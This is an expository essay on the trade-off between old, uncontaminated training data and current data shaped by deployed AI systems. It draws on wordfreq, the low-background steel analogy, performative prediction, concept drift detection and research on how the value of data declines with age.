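# Clean but Old, or Current but Contaminated: Choosing Training Data When AI Changes the World It Learns From

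## The choice between old records and new ones

An AI system learns from records of the world, such as web pages or the outcomes of hospital patients. Once people use the system, it influences later records. Writers draft with a chatbot, and the words it overuses spread across the web. Doctors treat the patients a risk score flags, and some of the deaths it predicted never happen. Whoever trains the next system therefore has to choose between old records, which the first system could not have influenced, and new ones, which show the present world but include the system's effects. For example, the maintainer of a well-known database of word frequencies stopped at 2021, largely to keep AI-generated text out.

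The database is Robyn Speer's *wordfreq*, a free software library that gives the frequency of words in more than 40 languages. Speer combined eight kinds of text, including Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, web pages and posts from Twitter and Reddit. For each word, *wordfreq* drops the highest and lowest frequencies among the sources and averages the rest, then rescales the whole list to add up to 1. In English, "the" accounts for about one word in 19, while "frequency" appears about 23 times per million words. Programs use these figures to pick out the informative words in a text. ConceptNet's blog post *wordfreq* gives the example of a product review, where "defective" matters far more than "use". Academics also used the database to study how language changes, according to 404 Media's *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down*.

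In 2024 Speer announced that the data would no longer be updated. "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans," Speer wrote in the announcement, which jmason.ie (2024) quoted on 19 September and Tesio reposted as *Why wordfreq will not be updated*. Speer complained that the open web, one of the database's sources, had filled up with text from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Counting that text would skew the frequencies. Speer's example was "delve", which ChatGPT produced so often that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) also traced a rise in such words in scientific abstracts between 2020 and 2024, plausibly caused by AI use, and *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) lists words that models overuse in many languages other than English.

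Speer had other reasons for ending the project, including not wanting any part in work that could help generative AI. Twitter, by then called X, no longer offered its raw data, and Reddit had begun selling the archives it used to publish for free. Without those two sources, even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not have been enough to bring the project back.

The freeze kept machine-written text out of the counts, but it also means the database becomes more outdated every year. In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, introduced the term "vibe coding" for building software by talking to an AI system instead of writing the code by hand. Collins Dictionary made it the word of the year (Hindustan Times, *From parasocial to vibe coding*, 2025). The database has no count for the phrase, so a program that looks it up gets an estimate based on the separate frequencies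 of "vibe" and "coding". Speer warns that this method can wildly overstate the frequency of unusual combinations. For example, it estimates that "owl-flavored" occurs about twice per million words. A single word that was too rare for the lists in 2021 still gets the default value of 0, however common it has become since.

Words already in the lists can also go out of date, because text from before 2022 can't show how their use has changed since. Cambridge Dictionary chose "human" for 2026, pointing to phrases such as "human-written" and "human-made", which tell readers that a person created something. Oxford's choice, "slopaganda", goes back to the 1920s, but three researchers gave it an AI sense only in late 2025, and its relative frequency then rose by 1,300% in a year, according to Mint's *Oxford names 'slopaganda' Word of the Year 2026* (2026).

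Dictionary publishers have made the opposite choice and kept collecting. Collins draws its new words from a database of 27 billion words that includes social media, according to KSL's *Collins Dictionary chooses 'mogging' as its 2026 word of the year* (2026). Oxford's collection grows by 150 million words a month through automatic feeds from online media, according to Down To Earth's *Slop, vibe coding and glazing* (2025). These collections keep up with the language, but a rise in a word's count can come from people, models or both. This is a serious worry for "delve" but probably a small one for "mogging", slang for outshining someone, since mostly young people use that word, and they use it in jest.

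### Training data, distributions, deployment and windows

Developers build a model from records called training data. An algorithm adjusts the model step by step until its outputs fit those records. A language model's training data are mostly text, while a hospital risk model's might be records of past patients, each with some measurements and a note of what happened afterwards.

A distribution is how often each possible value occurs. The English list in wordfreq is a distribution over words, in which each word has a share and the shares add up to 1. Models generally work best when new cases follow the same distribution as the training data, but the distribution may have changed since old records were collected. The database itself contains a small example of this problem. Its estimates of how often a four-digit number such as 2022 appears in text are based on the assumption that writers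 mention years near the present most often, with the present fixed as 2019 to 2039. Speer chose 2039 as a date by which a replacement would probably be ready. Without one, the estimates after 2039 will treat the current year as if it were in the future.

A deployed system is one that people use, so its outputs can affect what they write, decide or do. Its deployment date is when it could first influence the records that someone is collecting. For ChatGPT and text on the open web, that date is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released it to the public. Other systems have different dates. Pant (2025) points out in *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* that the Associated Press was describing its automated reports on company earnings as early as June 2015. A news archive that ends in 2021 is free of ChatGPT's influence but may still contain stories that other software wrote.

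A window is the past period from which a learner takes its records. The browser tool in 404 Media's *'Slop Evader' Lets You Surf the Web Like It's 2022* applies a window to everyday searching by showing only results from before 30 November 2022, the date ChatGPT was deployed. The window for wordfreq ends about a year earlier, in 2021, but its largest news source dates from 2014 and its book counts from 2012. Oxford's window moves forward every month.

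Records from before the deployment date are free of the system's influence, but they describe a world that has since changed. Later records describe the current world, but the system has helped to shape them. If a learner moves the end of its window forward, its data become more current but also carry more of the system's influence. The better choice depends on how fast the world is changing, how strongly the system affects the records, and what the learner is trying to estimate.

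Even within one language, and with the same two periods to choose from, old records can give the better answer for one expression and new records for another. Some invented figures show how. Suppose the aim is to know how often people, excluding machines, use an expression today. Say that people used "delve" 4 times per million words in 2021 and use it 5 times per million now, but machine-written text has raised the count on the web to 40. The old figure is wrong by 1 and the new one by 35. Say also that people use "vibe coding" 3 times per million words today, that the web count is 4, and that nobody used it in 2021. The old figure is then wrong by 3 and the new one by 1. If the aim were instead to know what a reader will meet on the web, including machine-written text, the new count would be right for both.

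### The comparison with low-background steel

People who want to preserve old data often compare it with low-background steel. An instrument that measures faint radioactivity needs a shield, and a radioactive shield spoils the measurement. Lynch (2007), in *A Historically Significant Shield for In Vivo Measurements*, describes rooms at US Department of Energy sites where staff measure small amounts of radioactive material inside people's bodies. Many of these rooms used steel from before the Second World War. It was unlikely to contain fallout because it was made before nuclear tests in the atmosphere began. For one such room, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used roughly 30 centimetres of hull plating from the battleship USS Indiana, according to Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors*.

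On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald compared data from before 2022 to the steel used in sensitive detectors, as Pant recounts. In March 2023 John Graham-Cumming, of the internet company Cloudflare, set up a website called Low-background Steel, which points to collections of text and other material from before AI generation became widespread. He described the project publicly in June 2025.

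The comparison fits because both materials have a fixed stock with a cutoff date, and nobody can now produce more text from 2021 or more steel from 1940. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, argue that companies that ran e-mail, messaging or photo storage before 2022 hold large private collections of this older data, which newcomers cannot obtain, and that the law may have to open those collections to others.

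Relying on dates is difficult because, as Burden and colleagues note, anyone can easily alter a file's date stamp. Buyers of steel face a similar problem, so they ask where the metal came from. Jones, Berry and Richardson, a radiation specialist and two members of a maritime archaeology trust, examined whether demand for old steel explains the illegal salvage of warships. They report that most buyers would be reluctant to take steel of uncertain origin. A text archive also needs a record of where its contents came from, and a date is only part of that record.

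The comparison with steel fails because old text, unlike old steel, may not do its job as well as new. A hull plate from 1940 stops radiation as well as a new plate of the same thickness. But a model trained only on text from 2021 or earlier has had no chance to learn what "vibe coding" means, however free of machine writing that text is. *Scientific American* raised this objection in July 2023, months after the comparison became popular, as Pant notes. Age does no harm for some uses, such as a linguist's study of how newspapers were written in 2019, but most people who train a model want it to work on future cases.

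Steel is also easier to check than text, because laboratories can measure a sample's radioactivity and reject it if the reading is too high. Physicists now obtain much of the steel they need this way. The team behind PandaX-II, a dark matter experiment, ordered new stainless steel made for the purpose and found very little radioactive cobalt in it. Jones and colleagues describe an Italian experiment that tested several commercial steels and took the cleanest. They found no evidence of widespread demand for pre-nuclear steel today, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Burden and colleagues that such steel became essential for nuclear and medical sensors. Text has no comparable test, and Burden and colleagues consider methods for detecting machine-written text not very effective. New clean records are still possible if someone arranges in advance to keep the system away from the people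 or cases that produce them.

The last difference is that the air used to make steel has become far cleaner since 1963, while the web has become more contaminated since 2022. Fallout peaked in 1963, when the main nuclear powers agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, and has since fallen by more than 95 per cent, according to BBC Science Focus' *Why WWII shipwrecks could soon help solve a cosmic mystery*. Fallout may never have been the main source of contamination in steel, though. Jones and colleagues found no measurements of weapons fallout in steel, and they think most contamination comes from radioactive material that accidentally gets into recycled scrap. For the web, Burden and colleagues expect that data collected later will contain more machine-written text.

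## What it means for a record to be contaminated

A record is contaminated if it would have been different had nobody deployed a particular system. The contamination is the difference between the actual record and the one that would have existed without the system. In the invented figures for "delve" given earlier, it is the 35 uses per million words that machine-written text added to the web count.

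Once the system is in use, nobody can observe what the record would have been without it. Researchers have to estimate this, usually from people, words or cases that the system did not affect, and can get it wrong. A date after deployment shows only that contamination was possible. A diary handwritten in 2024 by someone who had no help from a chatbot and no exposure to one may be as clean as a diary from 1994.

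### Four routes

An AI system contaminates a record most directly by writing it. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran almost half a million English-language pages from the Common Crawl web archive through a program that detects machine-written text. In a sample from July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. In early 2026 the program flagged about 9% of pages on commercial (.com) addresses and about 1% on .edu and .gov. It also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the low figures for universities and government may be mostly false alarms.

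A system can also change the outcome that someone later records. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. A record of the default would be accurate, but the applicant might not have defaulted without the model. A prediction can also help prevent the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) discusses US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. When the help works, the student graduates and the prediction looks wrong. The same problem arises when doctors treat hospital patients because of a risk score.

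Thirdly, a system can determine which cases are recorded. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has no repayment history for the applicants its model turned down. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes similar gaps in hiring, where employers learn only about the people they hired, and in policing, where officers register crime only in the neighbourhoods they patrol. It also describes voice assistants that work badly for non-native speakers. Those users give up, so the company's new recordings come mostly from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers. Each recording may be the same as it would have been without the system, but the collection is contaminated because other recordings are missing. The definition therefore has to apply to whole collections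 as well as to single records.

Finally, a system can change the people who make the records. Pagan and colleagues cite work on news recommendations that shift a reader's political opinions. If that reader later answers a survey, the answer contains no machine output, but it may differ from the one the reader would have given without the recommendations.

A model can contaminate records in several ways at once. A lender may use one to refuse some applicants and raise the rates of others, while still others rearrange their finances to get a better score.

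### Chatbot vocabulary in unaided speech

Influence on people is the hardest route to measure, because readers can rarely tell from written text whether a person chose a word or pasted it. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* found that words which models overuse had become more common in news writing, while matched comparison words had not. This could be because journalists used chatbots to draft their articles. Two groups of researchers therefore studied unscripted podcasts, where speakers mostly choose their words on the spot.

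Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, half from before 2022 and half from after. Twenty words that chatbots overuse became moderately more common as a group, while 87 of their synonyms showed no significant change. Among the twenty, "delve" rose by 47%, but from so few uses that the rise was not statistically significant, and "crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer. Anderson and colleagues left open whether the overall rise came from chatbots or from ordinary language change.

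In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the cause using a much larger collection, which now covers 737,083 hours of conversation and runs to April 2026. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they combined words it neither favours nor avoids, weighting them so that their combined frequency followed that of the favoured word before ChatGPT's release. This combination, called a synthetic control, estimates how often people would have said the favoured word without ChatGPT.

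Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers in science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more than the estimate. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their comparisons, and the increase was clear for 13 of them. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates, they found no such acceleration, which makes an existing trend a less likely explanation.

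Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the latest months of a sample covering all kinds of podcasts, it was 35% below the estimate. Yakura and colleagues think that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and that OpenAI had also changed its models to use it less. If they are right, the low count is contaminated too, because people would have said "delve" more often without chatbots. Removing every machine-written sentence from a collection would not correct it.

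In an experiment, the same researchers had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

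The experiment shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot, though only over a few minutes. The podcasts show a lasting change, but the estimate depends on the comparison words being unaffected, and the speakers are a self-selected group of English-speaking hosts and guests. Together they make a good case that some chatbot vocabulary has entered human speech. A paper can therefore contain such words even if its author didn't copy them from a model, as *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) points out about research on human-computer interaction.

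### Other faults that contamination resembles

Machine-learning researchers often use "contamination" to mean benchmark leakage, in which test questions get into a model's training data and the model scores well because it has seen the answers. A leaked question can be clean in the sense used here, for example if a teacher wrote it in 2015. Contamination also differs from data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants records to make a future model misbehave, which they can do before any system is in use. Most contamination is a side effect of people using a system normally.

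Contamination often pushes many records the same way, so collecting more of them doesn't help, whereas noise (random error, such as typing mistakes) tends to average out. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three language models revise 86 student essays. By a measure of meaning, the students' own revisions had moved the essays in many directions, while the models' moved them further and in a common direction.

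Clean records can also be biased. If loan officers in 1990 turned down women who would have repaid, their files are biased, though no AI system was involved. Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback from a system can preserve a bias, strengthen it or reduce it. A contaminated collection may therefore be less biased than the clean one before it.

### Performative prediction

The standard mathematical treatment comes from Perdomo and colleagues. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let D(θ) be the distribution of records that results when people use that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes a single distribution D and looks for the θ with the smallest average error on it. In performative prediction, choosing a different θ also changes the distribution. The quantity of interest is the performative risk:

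PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ(z; θ), the loss, measures how wrong the model is about record z. The parameters θ appear twice because the model both makes the predictions and affects the records used to test them.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Each toss has a feature x, either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, while the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Here μ is the bias the coin would have without the model, and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the toss. If both are 0.2, then without a model 70% of tosses with x = +1 come up heads. A model trained on those tosses predicts 70%, but using it raises the true figure to 74%. Retraining on the new tosses raises the prediction to 74% and the true figure to 74.8%. After a few more rounds, both settle at 75%.

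A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the records that result from its use produces the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is smooth and curved enough, and if small changes to the model change the data only slightly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of methods that learn as data arrive.

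The stable model's predictions are correct on average, but its records are still contaminated by 5 percentage points, because only 70% of tosses would have come up heads without it. Accurate predictions on current records are therefore no evidence that the records are clean. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts 83% when the true figure is about 77%. Its risk is lowest despite this error because a high forecast makes the tosses more lopsided, and lopsided tosses are easier to predict.

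Two assumptions limit how well this framework applies to real records. Perdomo and colleagues take the map from models to distributions as fixed, so deploying the same model in 2023 and in 2026 must produce the same distribution. That rules out any change in the world that the model did not cause. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic version also has no memory, so the world responds to each model as if it were the first. This fits language poorly, because people who picked up "meticulous" from one chatbot won't stop using it as soon as the company releases another.

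Adding a date removes the first assumption. Let Dₜ(θ) be the distribution at time t with the model in use, and Dₜ(∅) the distribution at the same time with no model. Contamination is the difference between the two. After a full release, a developer can collect records only from Dₜ(θ). *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) notes that data exist only for models already deployed, and that estimating the effect of any other choice requires extrapolation. Using no model is one of those other choices, unless the developer has kept some people or cases away from the system.

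### Performative and intrinsic drift

Concept drift is any change over time in the process that generates records. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) divides it by cause. Drift caused by a deployed model's predictions is performative, and all other drift is intrinsic. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples of both. An ageing population causes intrinsic drift, while a triage system that changes which patients arrive causes performative drift.

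It is often impossible to tell from the records alone whether the model or something else caused a change. A bank that sees defaults rise can't tell from the count whether the cause was a recession or its own interest rates. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that changes with different causes can look the same in the joint distribution of features and outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak call a shift "endogenous" if the model caused it, but Barboza and colleagues use the word for a change in how one variable affects another, whatever the cause.

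Gower-Winter and colleagues get around the problem by making predictions that have nothing to do with the truth and checking whether later cases follow them. Their method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, works on a data stream, in which cases arrive one after another. Suppose the cases are loan applications. The experimenter divides the range of one feature, such as income, into bands. Applicants in the first band get the prediction "will repay", those in the next get "will default", and the predictions keep alternating across the remaining bands. After a fixed number of cases, called the trial length, the experimenter swaps the two predictions. On a chart of income against time, the predictions form a checkerboard.

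The next stage compares the first and last cases of each trial, by default 100 of each. For each class, such as people who will in fact repay, the method calculates how much its density changed where the checkerboard's predictions were right and how much where they were wrong. The last stage tests statistically whether those two sets of changes differ. If predictions attract similar cases, a class should grow where the checkerboard predicts it and stop growing there after the swap. A recession could also bring in more people who will default, but that increase would not move from band to band each time the experimenter swapped the labels.

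Gower-Winter and colleagues first tested the method on artificial streams of 100,000 cases, in which they could set the strength of the performative drift. It detected strong drift reliably and weak drift less often, and longer trials improved detection. When there was no performative drift, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs. Sudden intrinsic changes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. The researchers then added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect for water quality and loan applications, except when the drift was very weak. It failed on credit card fraud, where only 0.172% of the cases were fraudulent. They knew of no real dataset with confirmed performative drift, so the method has yet to be tested on naturally occurring feedback.

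It also relies on several assumptions. The operator must be free to deliberately give some cases wrong predictions, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but hardly for cancer diagnoses. The true outcomes must become known, and both classes must be reasonably common. People must respond within a single trial, and the new cases must be similar enough to the old ones to fall into the same band. Intrinsic drift must not happen to move cases between bands at the same times as the swaps.

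Even when all of this holds, the method can miss contamination, because it detects drift and contamination can persist after drift has stopped. Once a model reaches a stable point, its records no longer change. In the coin example, the figure would stay at 75%, which is 5 points too high for anyone who wants to know about the coin without the model. A positive result also doesn't show what the records would have looked like without the model, so it can't be used to correct them. Retraining on newer data may not help, because each update can add more performative drift, as *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns.

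### When contamination is an error

Whether contamination matters depends on the target, the quantity that a learner is trying to estimate. Let R be a record as it is, R⁰ the same record as it would have been without the system, and C the contamination, so that R = R⁰ + C. If the target is T, the error from using the record is:

R − T = (R⁰ − T) + C

The record's error equals C if the target is R⁰ and zero if the target is R itself, in which case removing the contamination would create an error. For targets between these two, C may add to another fault in the record or partly cancel it.

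An autocomplete tool, which suggests the next word as someone types, should predict what its users will write today. If they now write "showcase" more often because of chatbots, the tool should suggest it more often, and training it on text from 2021 would make it worse. But a linguist who studies human usage can't treat today's text as evidence. Anderson and colleagues explain that before chatbots, linguists could assume a person had written any text they found. They no longer can, so the group turned to podcasts.

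Even "human usage" can mean two things. One linguist may want to know which words people choose now, whatever has influenced them. Unscripted speech is a good source for that, and the 44% rise in "delve" is a finding. Another may want to know how English would have developed without chatbots, and for this linguist the same recordings overstate "delve" in early 2024 and understate it later. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer independent of the machines, which is a problem for AI developers who had hoped fresh human language would keep future models from degrading as they train on machine-written text.

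A bank has a similar choice of targets. To forecast next year's losses under its present policy, it needs data that include the defaults its own interest rates helped to cause. But to decide what rate to charge, it needs to know how the same customers would behave at other rates, and its current records can mislead it about that.

### Two difficult cases

Under the definition, contamination in a text that a person wrote and a chatbot edited depends on how far it differs from what the writer would have produced alone, so the text need not be classified as human or machine-written. The 86 essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used allow an unusually direct comparison. Students wrote them in 2021, received comments from an expert and revised them without a chatbot. The researchers then gave the same drafts and comments to the three language models. The models' versions should be compared with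 the students' second drafts, which show how the essays were revised without AI, rather than with the first drafts, which the students would have changed anyway.

The models replaced much more of the vocabulary than the students had, and they cut pronouns by 40 to 60%. Even when told to make only minimal edits, they removed 31 to 56% of the pronouns. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edited essay is contaminated as a record of that student's opinion, though most of its argument is the student's own. Correcting a spelling mistake would also contaminate the essay, but only very slightly, and in a way that wouldn't matter to anyone studying opinions.

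Using a chatbot doesn't always leave a measurable trace. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, people who consulted one mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without access to one. People who had it write most of the text were far more likely to end up neutral on the question. An "AI-assisted" label would cover both kinds of use. Detectors don't help much either, because they are less accurate on human writing that AI has revised, according to research that *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reviews.

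The other case is a blog post that someone wrote in 2019 to rank well in a search engine. It might be a banana bread recipe that begins with 800 words of family history and repeats "easy banana bread" in every paragraph, because the author believed this would put it higher in the results. The post is clean with respect to ChatGPT, which did not exist yet, but contaminated with respect to the search engine, because the author would have written something else without it. A person wrote every word, but the search engine influenced what that person chose to write. Loan applicants similarly change their payment habits to suit a credit model, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of performative prediction.

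So "clean" means little until someone names the system. Otherwise hardly any record would qualify, since printing presses, telephones and spelling checkers have all affected how people write. Whether records from before 2022 are clean enough depends on which earlier systems matter for the purpose. For example, the banana bread post is good evidence of what people found on the web in 2019, but poor evidence of how its author would explain the recipe to a friend.

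## What it means for a record to be stale

A record is stale to the extent that it has become less useful because the world has changed since its date, even if it was accurate at the time. The recipe in the 2019 blog post probably still makes good banana bread, but the post has lost some of its value as evidence of what people find on the web today. A record of something that never changes does not go stale, however old it is.

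A record from before the deployment date has C = 0 in the error formula R − T = (R⁰ − T) + C, so its whole error is R⁰ − T. This error includes staleness as well as ordinary bias and mistakes.

### New cases and new answers

Concept drift can change which cases turn up, or which answers are right for them. Let X be what a learner sees of a case and Y what it has to predict. The probability of a given pair at time t is:

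Pₜ(X, Y) = Pₜ(X) × Pₜ(Y | X)

Pₜ(X) is how common cases of kind X are at time t, and Pₜ(Y | X) is the probability that the answer for such a case is Y. For a phone keyboard that suggests words, X is the text so far and Y is the next word. Pₜ(X) changes when people start writing about a new subject, and Pₜ(Y | X) changes when the same text leads to a different next word. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues give the example of "download Windows" in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2021), where the next word might have been "XP" in 2002 and "10" in 2020.

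If only P(X) has changed, each old record is still right about its own case, but the collection has too few of the cases that are now common. A learner can sometimes compensate by giving those cases more weight. If P(Y | X) has changed, the old records reflect an outdated relationship between X and Y, and reweighting the cases won't correct it.

In practice the two often change together. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, had models guess the party of US politicians from their tweets. In 2015 the Republican tweets in the collection outnumbered the Democratic ones by more than two to one, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. If tweets from both parties were equally likely to be Thanksgiving greetings, a greeting probably came from a Republican in 2015 and from a Democrat in 2020. The topics of the tweets had also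 changed. Luu and colleagues distinguish "task shift", a change in the link between text and label, from "language shift", a change in how people write, but they didn't try to separate the two because they thought it would be too hard.

*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes a similar problem in search tools, which can return documents that were once accurate but no longer answer the question. It distinguishes changes in the meaning of words from changes in the facts.

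Performative and intrinsic drift can both make a record stale, depending on the target. The autocomplete tool has to keep up with both, but only intrinsic drift matters to the linguist interested in English without chatbots.

### Staleness measured as lost data

*Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) measures staleness as a loss of data, because a fall in accuracy is hard to compare between tasks. It defines the equivalent size of an old dataset as the amount of current data that would train an equally good model.

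To find the equivalent size, they train a model on the old text and measure its loss on current text. They then train the same kind of model on larger and larger samples of current text, which produces a learning curve showing the expected loss for each amount of data. The equivalent size is the amount of current text at which the expected loss matches that of the old model. If 100 megabytes of old text do as well as 80 megabytes of current text, the old dataset has kept 80% of its value.

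The researchers applied this to Reddit posts and comments from 2006 to 2018. For each period, usually a month, they trained small versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the next word, using samples of 1.25 million to 40 million words. They then tested the models on text from all the other periods. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was roughly as useful for training as 50 megabytes of current text.

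The method is imprecise for fairly fresh data. A learning curve flattens as the dataset grows, so near the full 100 megabytes a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the estimated size. Some estimates even exceeded 100 megabytes. Reddit was also growing quickly, and later months were harder for every model to predict, which Valavi and colleagues attribute to a wider range of subjects and styles. Some of the lost value may therefore come from a change in who was posting, even if each person's writing stayed the same.

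### Why unlimited old data has a limited value

Valavi and colleagues prove that collecting more old data can make up for its age only up to a point. If the distribution has changed at all, even an unlimited amount of old data is worth only a finite amount of current data.

Suppose the aim is to know what share of people write "email" without a hyphen, and the share was 60% at the time of the old records but is 70% now. A huge sample of old records gives almost exactly 60%, which is 10 points too low, and adding more of them doesn't reduce the error. A random sample of 21 current records is about as accurate as any number of old ones, because its typical error is also 10 points, but that error is due to chance and shrinks as the sample grows.

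| Old records | Worth in current records | Value kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 62% |
| 100 | 16.9 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 2% |
| Unlimited | 21 | 0% |

A small sample keeps much of its value as it ages because most of its error would have come from chance anyway. In a large sample, chance causes little error, so nearly all of it comes from changes in the world. Valavi and colleagues prove, under some further assumptions, that the share of value lost always rises with the size of the dataset. Their figure of half the value lost after seven years is for 100 megabytes, so a much larger collection of the same age would have lost more. No single yearly discount is therefore right for datasets of every size.

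The general argument uses the loss. Let P_old be the distribution that produced the old text and P_now the current one. With unlimited old text, a good enough model learns P_old exactly. Its average loss on current text is then:

H(P_now) + KL(P_now ‖ P_old)

H(P_now) is the entropy of current text, the loss that remains even for a model that knows P_now perfectly, since nobody can predict every next word. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using the old probabilities:

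KL(P_now ‖ P_old) = the sum over all outcomes w of P_now(w) × log [P_now(w) / P_old(w)]

The extra term in the old model's loss is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A model trained on current text has no such term in the long run, so its loss approaches H(P_now) as the dataset grows. At some finite dataset size, its loss must match the old model's, and the old data can be worth at most that much current text.

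The divergence is large when something common today was almost absent from the old text. Valavi and colleagues mention "covfefe", which went viral after Donald Trump tweeted it. They say no dataset had recorded it before, so more text from earlier years would not have helped a model predict it.

A finite limit may be very high. If the share of people writing "email" had moved by only 1 point, from 69% to 70%, unlimited old records would be worth 2,100 current ones. If it had moved by a tenth of a point, they would be worth 210,000, more than many projects could collect. The proof assumes that the model ends up with the old distribution. Someone who knew that the share had been rising by a point a year could correct the old figure, though Valavi and colleagues doubt that anyone can anticipate new words or inventions this way. Even with this limit, mixing old records with new ones can reduce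 the error due to chance.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

The 2021 paper by Valavi and colleagues applies the same measure to Reddit forums on particular subjects. It follows text from October 2012 through later years and shows that text can lose its value in different ways.

In the politics forum, the drift was sudden. The 2012 text lost most of its value during 2015 and was worth least in February 2016, months before the US presidential election. Valavi and colleagues suspect that political discussion had changed drastically. Across Reddit as a whole, where a shock in one forum matters little, the drift was gradual and the text lost value steadily. In the hockey forum, the drift was partly recurring, as the value of old text rose and fell with the sporting season. When drift recurs, newer records aren't always better. For example, last winter's posts may be a better guide to this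 winter's discussion than last summer's.

The researchers also estimated a half-life for each subject, the time in which a 100-megabyte dataset loses half its value. It was 8.2 years for Reddit as a whole, 2.8 for hockey, 3.0 for world news, 4.6 for politics, 12.8 for technology and 67 for relationships. The figure for history was 169 years, but this is extrapolated from little more than a decade of posts, so it shows only that discussion of the past hardly aged. A half-life also assumes a smooth decline, which poorly describes what happened in the politics forum.

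Half-lives varied by sport, with 3.7 years for the National Basketball Association and 6.9 for the National Football League. Valavi and colleagues think this is because basketball teams played 82 games a season and football teams only 16, so basketball produced more news. Baseball doesn't fit this pattern, because its teams played 162 games but its half-life was 5.7 years. The researchers suggest that longer careers in baseball offset the effect of the extra games.

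### The same record for different tasks

The same record can be stale for one task and useful for another. In a forum thread from 2005, students might explain long division in the slang of the time. The arithmetic is still correct, but a model that learned its slang from the thread would sound dated.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, came close to testing this contrast on a large scale. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on web text from May 2013 to July 2024, one month at a time. They tested the models on answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, including answers from months the models had not yet reached. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly, and compared it with that of a model trained on all the months together. On future answers, perplexity was about 15% higher than that model's for programming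 (from the Stack Overflow site) and about 1% higher for mathematics.

Li and colleagues then had each update draw equally on all the months so far, so the models kept seeing old pages. The gap for programming widened to about 19%, while for mathematics the models did about 2% better than the benchmark. In tests on documentation for two software libraries, old pages likewise helped with NumPy, whose origins go back to 1995, but hurt with PyTorch, which dates from 2016 and so does not appear in the earliest pages.

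An old collection can be better than a new one because of what it happens to include. The most useful pages for mathematics were those from before February 2016. The likely reason is that the earlier crawls contained more relevant pages, since mathematics itself is very unlikely to have got worse.

Other work has found an equally wide range. Luu and colleagues reported in 2021 that a five-year gap between training and testing could lower a model's score by 40 points out of 100 when it guessed a politician's party from a tweet, but by as little as 1 point when it guessed the star rating of a Yelp review. The words people use to praise a meal evidently change slowly. News goes out of date much faster. *Are LLMs Prescient?* tests models on questions about each day's events and finds that they do worse as their training data age. Letting the models look up articles can improve their answers,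 but the decline continues.

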